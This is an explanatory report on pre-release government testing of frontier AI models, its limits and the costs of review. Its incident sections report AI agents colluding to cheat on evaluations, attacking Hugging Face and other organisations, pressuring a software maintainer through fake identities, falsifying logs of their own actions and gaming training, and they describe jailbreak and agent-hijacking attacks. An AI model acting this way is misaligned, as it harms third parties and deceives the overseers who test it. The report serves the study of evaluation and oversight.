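Testers measure a model's abilities by giving it dangerous tasks in a setting meant to be safe. For hacking, they often use "capture the flag" challenges, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. A cyber range is harder, because the model must take over a simulated network in many steps. For biology and chemistry, testers rely on less direct evidence, such as the model's answers to questions written by specialists. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*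 (2026) describes a new test of this kind, DualChem, which should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

A model that refuses to answer can look the same as one that does not know the answer. Testers therefore measure abilities on versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and attack the safeguards separately. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work for almost any forbidden request instead of just one.

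Developers do not always give testers this access. In September 2026 the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

### What published evaluations found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest public example of government tests that led to repairs. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

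The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining parts of its monitoring software. OpenAI does not say when it made each repair, but the teams had about two months before the first launch, so it almost certainly made some of them before then.

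CAISI examined a different danger, that an outsider could hijack ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. The team found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences, and it would have reported them as harmless if it had stopped there. After further work, it combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but customers already had the product.

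In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, despite the order in June to stop publishing its assessments. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the results preliminary.

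The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

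The institutes also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-protected network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, and CAISI reported no fix before the weights were due to be released.

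### Why a test can give the wrong answer

A test measures what the testers got a model to do, which may be much less than it can do. AISI found that the limit on an agent's computing power affects even how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. Kimi K3 had 100 million tokens for each attempt on the range, and a foreign intelligence agency might pay for far more. Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, because a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

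Scores can be too high as well. CAISI read the records of 40 hacking challenges and found three instances where GPT-5 had found the solution online instead of working it out. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to study how a model reached its answers, which takes much longer than counting the correct ones.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. This is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives people, than for tests of skill, although a model could also do badly on a skill test on purpose. Realistic tests help, but they are hard to build. In 2026, an agent in a closed AISI test environment worked out which organisation was running the test, despite the institute's first attempts to prevent this.

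A model can also become more capable after the test, when its developer updates it or customers connect it to new tools. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. A month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten and became the first to complete a second range, in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the improvement on the first range could be luck, but the success on the second suggests a real gain. A certificate based on the April version would have been out of date by mid-May.

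Tests also become outdated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months". Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test cannot show which one is most dangerous.

Short access makes it harder to find new dangers. Executive Order 14409 allows at most thirty days of access, which may be enough to run an existing hacking test. But a tester who suspects a new danger has to design a test, try it on older models and decide what counts as a failure. The tester is then likely to report on the familiar dangers and leave the suspected one until after the model is on sale.

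### What a thousand clean trials can show

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it handles every one safely. If the model has the same chance *p* of failing each request, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When a model passes all *n* trials, statisticians estimate how high its true failure rate *p* could reasonably be by finding the value at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*. This 95 per cent upper bound is 0.3 per cent for 1,000 clean trials, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. The tester would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

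A test of normal size can easily miss a rare failure. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have only a 4 per cent chance of seeing a break-in, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* describes an incident from January that the review missed, so the true rate was probably higher.

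Real use is worse than the formula assumes, partly because the trials in a test are rarely independent. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from a single scenario, in which the invented target happened to share its name with a real company's website. A tester could have run thousands of other scenarios without learning anything about that one.

The formula also applies only if users make the same kinds of requests as the testers, but attackers look for requests that make the model fail. They can try again and tell others what worked. If a method succeeds half the time, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did, someone who tries it five times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. And the formula counts every failure equally, although one answer that helps somebody spread a disease could matter more than thousands of rude or mistaken ones.

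### Harm while a model is still in testing

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

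OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking challenges, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and began to cooperate on ways to cheat. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

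OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

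According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Government testers might therefore never have received it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had reviewed, was also involved, but without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to it. OpenAI started the tests on 8 July, the day Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

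Other organisations then disclosed similar incidents from their own tests.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | Models | What the models did | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face | They escaped from a closed test environment |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Broke into three organisations' systems | A setup error left access open |
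| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into a company and changed its internal systems | A setup error left access open |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | The testers had allowed access |

Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* is the source of the details about Meta, which confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Meta and Anthropic had been working with the same outside testing company, Irregular.

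Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the company sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing its own aims. That is a reasonable defence for only part of what happened, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

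AISI's case is the most awkward for supporters of government review, because the government ran the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents went beyond their task in ten of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It admitted that its monitoring was not designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

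Nine of the ten bad runs involved Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs. That is a rate of about 21 per cent, nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The two figures count different things, since AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins by several models. Still, such a large gap suggests that failure rates depend heavily on the task and the surroundings, and that the rate in one test may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

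Before the June launch of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, AISI helped attack its safeguards to test whether a person could misuse the model. But the danger that appeared in July was that the model would deceive people without being asked to. AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour of that extent and severity.

Mandatory review would create more places where something like this could go wrong, because more people would be running powerful models with the safeguards off. Testers can reduce the danger considerably. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check the test environment before each evaluation, make sure every task can be solved, and use monitoring that can stop a run immediately. A law that requires testing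 should require similar precautions from the government's own laboratory.

### Models that anyone can download and change

OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for every customer within a day because it ran the product on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one.

Testers also have to judge altered versions of a model that do not exist yet. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing, so a test of the original safeguards reveals little about the altered version. OpenAI dealt with this problem better by training gpt-oss to misbehave before testing it, but someone with better methods may make the same weights more capable two years later.

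A developer can try to make the change harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has little harmful knowledge. AISI reported in October 2026 that this was effective in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive further training. This approach may delay an amateur more than a well-equipped laboratory.

Governments get some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, because the best ones trail the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Similarly, on "The Last Ones", the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in July, about the same as the 16 steps AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

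Tests of closed models can therefore give officials a rough idea of what anyone will be able to download half a year later. Officials can use that time to help hospitals and software companies fix weaknesses. Testing is valuable for this purpose even where nobody has the power to stop a release, and the American framework's exemption for open-weight models does not prevent it. But the benefit shrinks as the gap between closed and downloadable models narrows, and fixing software does not protect against a biological weapon.

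### What imperfect tests are good for

These limits mean that a passed test does not prove a model is safe, but they are a weak reason to stop testing. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in 2025 to measure and improve its monitoring. By the end of that work, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. They could still be broken, but a new universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings during development that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

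Tests also leave a record. Because AISI has used the same ranges on many models, it can show how quickly the models' skills are growing and how far open-weight models lag behind. A dated result makes it harder for a developer to say after an accident that nobody could have known. Testers can also add a danger that once surprised them to later tests. In September 2026, two months after its own incident, AISI reported on simulations that gave models a chance to attack the software supply chain without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

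Continuous review, in which outsiders examine models throughout training and internal use, would add evidence that tests of a finished model cannot provide. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of work and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty, including some that rewarded cheating. The company later trained a model on 80 such tasks as an experiment. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, much as OpenAI's agents had. An examiner who had seen the faulty tasks in April could have asked about this danger before anyone considered releasing the model.

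Such an examiner could also watch for incidents and investigate them while the evidence is fresh. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release.

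METR's six days at OpenAI also show how difficult continuous review would be. The three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had limited the inquiry to certain dates and to the behaviour of the agents under investigation, so METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or what those agents did to its computers afterwards. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications that METR saw were small and easy to notice, but examiners who rely on such records will need to keep them where the models cannot change them.

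## What review costs in speed, competition and innovation

Even when a test is good, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Opponents of pre-release review say that it makes customers wait, creates extra work and uncertainty for companies, keeps small firms out and helps China catch up. Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. For example, a shorter review reduces the wait but doesn't help a company that can't tell whether officials will want to review its model.

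### How long customers wait

The two American interventions of June 2026 provide the best figures on delay. Customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, and officials cleared it for general release 12 days later, as O'Malley reports for Techopedia. OpenAI launched it broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

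Anthropic had released Fable three days before the shutdown, so its customers lost a model they had just started to use. Most of OpenAI's customers had never had access to GPT-5.6. Both companies kept selling their older models, so they lost only the extra sales the new ones would have brought. Neither gave a figure for those sales when it announced the return to normal.

The companies made some use of the time. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Anthropic used the shutdown to train a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks that method more than 99 per cent of the time. But it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the intervention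 still inconvenienced customers after they got the model back. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the one working attack in the report. If that is right, customers got little extra safety from the intervention.

Delaying a model's release does not have to delay the development of the next one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and each one then spends 30 days in review. The first is ready on day 0 and goes on sale on day 30. During the review, the engineers start on the second model, using the first to help them. They finish it on day 90, and it goes on sale on day 120. Customers get every model 30 days late, but they still get a new one every 90 days. The wait can be shorter if officials test the model while the company is running its own tests. OpenAI, for example, spent several weeks attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards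 before the preview.

Review indirectly slows development somewhat. It delays the sales that help pay for the next model and the user feedback that reveals faults testers miss, and engineers lose research time answering officials' questions. These effects are much smaller than that of stopping work for a month.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can help build its successors would slow development on purpose. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic already observes delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock see this as a weakness, since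 Amodei hopes that pacing could gain a year or two. Someone worried about lost progress could find the result reassuring, although it depends on a simulation of events that have not happened.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of compliance costs differ enormously, and it helps to know who paid for them. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment drew on a study the Commission had commissioned from the research institute CEPS and two consultancies. For a typical "high-risk" AI system costing about €170,000, the Commission estimated that the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the AI Act's requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost.

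The same year, the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which estimated that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute that takes money from large technology companies. Researchers at CEPS replied that the costs applied only to high-risk systems, a small share of all AI systems, and that the highest rate applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. The Commission had its own interest in a low figure because it was proposing the law.

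Neither estimate covers frontier models, because the duties for general-purpose models entered the Act later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that argues for modest safety laws, gives a rough figure for those models. It cites the yearly budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, and assumes that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work. It compares this with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to the cost.

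That training cost looks much too high. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of building a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the true figure is $500 million, testing at $25 million adds 5 per cent to the cost, which a large developer can still afford. The estimate also leaves out audits, lawyers and better security.

The best-known figure on the American state laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta. It expects overriding the laws to yield $600 billion. Most of that is extra tax revenue, so the figure is almost no help in estimating what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer.

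Review can also take up staff and computing power that could otherwise have gone to new products. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. After the shutdown, it promised to assign engineers to government testers and give them a "significant compute allocation". The June order also made it important to know who is using a model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

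### Late launches in Europe

Lyons argues that European regulation has delayed product launches and discouraged investment, but gives no figures. Some products did reach Europe late. Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring. Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant in June 2024 and released it there nine months later.

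All three waits were much longer than a 30-day review, but no such review caused them. Regulators' questions about privacy held up Google and Meta, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. These cases are therefore weak evidence about safety testing, but they suggest that a company will hold a product back for months if it can't tell what a regulator will accept.

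### The cost of not knowing

Companies can plan around a fixed wait much more easily than around the possibility that officials will request a delay of unknown length a week before launch. Suppose officials clear half of all models immediately and delay the other half by 60 days. The average delay is 30 days, but a careful company has to schedule every advertising campaign and customer contract as if its model will be delayed by 60.

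In 2026, people on all sides complained that the government had no set procedure for approving frontier models. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process", and Anthropic wanted one that was durable and transparent. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business customers that the government still had no such procedure after Fable's return.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern measured how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited about seven months, or 34 per cent, longer than the companies that followed. Stern estimated that this delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The delay had little to do with how new the technology was. Approval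 became meaningfully faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device.

Medical devices are an imperfect comparison for AI models, because a device stays much the same for years while a developer replaces its best model within months. But if reviewers of AI models under the unpublished American framework behave like the FDA's reviewers, the first model with a new ability will wait longest, and written criteria would shorten the wait without removing any tests.

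### Small firms and new products

A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company. Astral Codex Ten allows $25 million for testing, which is 0.5 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion and 50 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Trevor Horwitz of the cybersecurity firm TrustNet says in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* that established developers can also cope with the wait more easily.

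The usual reply is to exempt small firms, as the American state laws do with their heaviest duties. But start-ups that build products on another company's model still have to wait when that model is late. An exemption can also discourage a company from growing past the threshold. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour rules that become much stricter when a firm reaches 50 employees. Firms just below the line were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have pushed them over it. They estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5 per cent. An AI company close to $500 million in revenue is growing too fast to stop there deliberately, but it might well limit the size of a model to stay just below a computing threshold.

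*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 to study the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared afterward, and the number of new ones fell by half. The economists estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so a drop in new apps also means fewer successful ones.

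Frontier review would be unlikely to have a similar effect. The privacy law applied to hobbyists and tiny companies with a few hundred users, whereas only a handful of developers train frontier models. The law also covered the whole store at once, so the study had no unaffected group of apps for comparison and had to rely largely on comparing the market before and after. It also didn't try to value the privacy that people gained. Its findings are still a good reason to avoid a review law with a very low threshold.

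Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2023) bears more directly on the choice between review and lighter rules, because it studies what happened when the government removed an approval requirement. The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device into a class with easier rules. Rogers compared those types with similar ones that the FDA didn't move. After the change, firms developed more and better devices, especially small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered the market, and prices for the related procedures fell. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and for some devices the rate of harm fell.

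Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain the last result. American law shields makers of devices with the FDA's strictest approval from many injury claims, so a company that no longer needs that approval also loses the shield and has more reason to be careful. This is the best evidence for replacing review with liability. But the FDA dropped the requirement for devices that doctors had used for years and that it thought it understood. A model with a new ability to attack computer networks has no such record, and its maker could not pay for the worst harm the model might cause. The result supports ending review once experience shows that a kind of model is safe, and it counts against the FRONTIER Act's legal shield for verifiers.

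Clear rules could also help AI companies sell their products. Lisa Falzone of Athena Security told TechTarget that passing a federal review, even a voluntary one, could become a "meaningful trust signal" for business buyers. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study with the accounting firm KPMG. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI, and about four in five said that safeguards such as independent checks, which KPMG sells, would make them trust it more. But a great many people were using AI without such checks, so reviews may matter more to hospitals and banks than to the average chatbot user.

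### The lead over China

The most common argument against any delay is that China would use the time to catch up. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that President Trump told the heads of American AI companies that they must not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who puts the American lead at six to nine months, as saying that "every month counts".

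*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a shorter lead for closed models. The best open-weight model on a combined set of benchmarks was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Because no better open-weight model appeared, the gap then grew by a day each day and stood at 93 days on 3 December.

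Other measures give longer leads. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's longer-run average, which has Chinese models trailing by seven months. The table subtracts the length of a review from each lead, assuming that the review delays every American release by that full length and doesn't delay any Chinese release.

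| Measure of the lead | Lead in days | Left after a 30-day review | Left after a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Kimi's weights came out | 64 | 34 | −26 |
| Raschka, on 3 December | 93 | 63 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 | About 120 | About 90 | About 30 |
| ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI on Chinese models | About 210 | About 180 | About 120 |

The first row describes real events. Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September. With an extra 30-day review, it would have come out around 1 October, still more than a month before Kimi, an equally good Chinese model that anyone could download. With an extra 90 days, Anthropic could not have sold it until 26 days after Kimi's release. On these figures, the industry's objection to the 90-day draft of the executive order was reasonable, but the same objection to 30 days is much weaker.

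Benchmarks may also make the lead look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies have not yet released.

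The subtraction in the table also exaggerates the loss because when American companies release a model later, Chinese developers start learning from it later too. Chinese developers learn from American models once those are on sale, partly through distillation, or training on the models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that without this and other ways of following the leaders, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. It therefore expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it.

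That argument is weaker if American companies can stop distillation by other means. Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that its new defences cut the data collected for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, a late release would hold Chinese developers back less, because they would learn less from each model. But users can still see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes, so a delay would probably still hold those developers back somewhat.

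How much a delay matters depends on what the lead is for. An American company can lose customers because of a month's delay, but its researchers and the American government have the model during the review. People who worry mainly about military power or about who builds superintelligence first should therefore care more about rules on training and internal use than about a wait before public release.

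Other policies can change the lead by more than a month. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. A government that can enforce such controls has more time for review.

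Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Without one, opponents of review can use this argument to reject a 30-day review whether the lead is three months or nine.

### Whether customers switch to Chinese models

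A company can also lose customers to Chinese competitors while keeping its technical lead. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August feared that buyers worried about suddenly losing access may "hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models". They attributed this risk to the surprise rather than to the testing itself.

At least one company has done what they describe. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say their security firm, Hacktron, began testing open-weight models because relying on the best closed ones was "getting risky". They mention export controls but complain more about safeguards that block security work or quietly make a model worse at it. Hugging Face had the same trouble when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, and it defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight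 model, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. If reviewers push developers towards stricter filters, as happened with Fable, some defenders may switch to Chinese models even if review causes no delay.

@IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. The last figure comes from the days just after Fable's return, while GPT-5.6 was still restricted. The government's actions in the last three weeks of that period can't have caused a rise that took 18 months, and without weekly figures nobody can tell how much they added to it.

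Price better explains most of the rise. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* calls the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter "a price story, not a capability story." @IT reports that Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5. Closed models still earned 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Customers seem to use cheap models for large amounts of routine work and pay for the best ones when quality matters. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch between models, so it is a poor guide to what large companies with direct contracts use.

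### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps show what each side has to believe. Reviewing a model is worth it when *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* is the chance that the review prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs $1 billion, including lost sales and inconvenience to customers. The table shows the chance of danger above which the benefits of review exceed its cost, if it prevents half of the harms it targets and if it prevents a tenth. All the numbers are invented.

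| Harm from a dangerous model | Review prevents half | Review prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never pays | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 20% | Never pays |
| $100 billion | 2% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 1% |

In the top row, even a model certain to be dangerous would not justify the review, because half of $1 billion is less than the review's cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over $1 billion of damage, so a review this expensive makes sense only for harms far above that minimum. With harm of $100 billion, the review is worth its cost if more than one model in 50 is dangerous.

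Amodei and other supporters of mandatory review mostly argue about *H*. They expect cyberattacks costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and they think no sum is high enough for a pandemic or a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such disasters are likely, so would choose a much smaller *p*. Lyons disputes *s*, arguing that officials can't predict what a model will do if its own developer can't. Sacks and Trump focus on *c*. If a month's delay cost the United States $20 billion in lost advantage over China, the break-even chance for a harm of $100 billion would rise from 2 to 40 per cent.

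Evidence can narrow some of these disagreements more easily than others. The events of 2026 provide real figures for the length of delays, and companies could disclose what they lost. Testers can estimate *s* for familiar dangers by planting weaknesses in a model and counting how many the reviewers find. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate *p* or *H*, the two inputs that matter most.

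The same formula applies to each extra day of review. Suppose the $1 billion covers 30 days, and another 60 days would cost $2 billion and raise the chance of preventing the harm from 50 to 70 per cent. With a harm of $100 billion, the first 30 days are worth their cost if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent, and the next 60 only if it is above 10 per cent.
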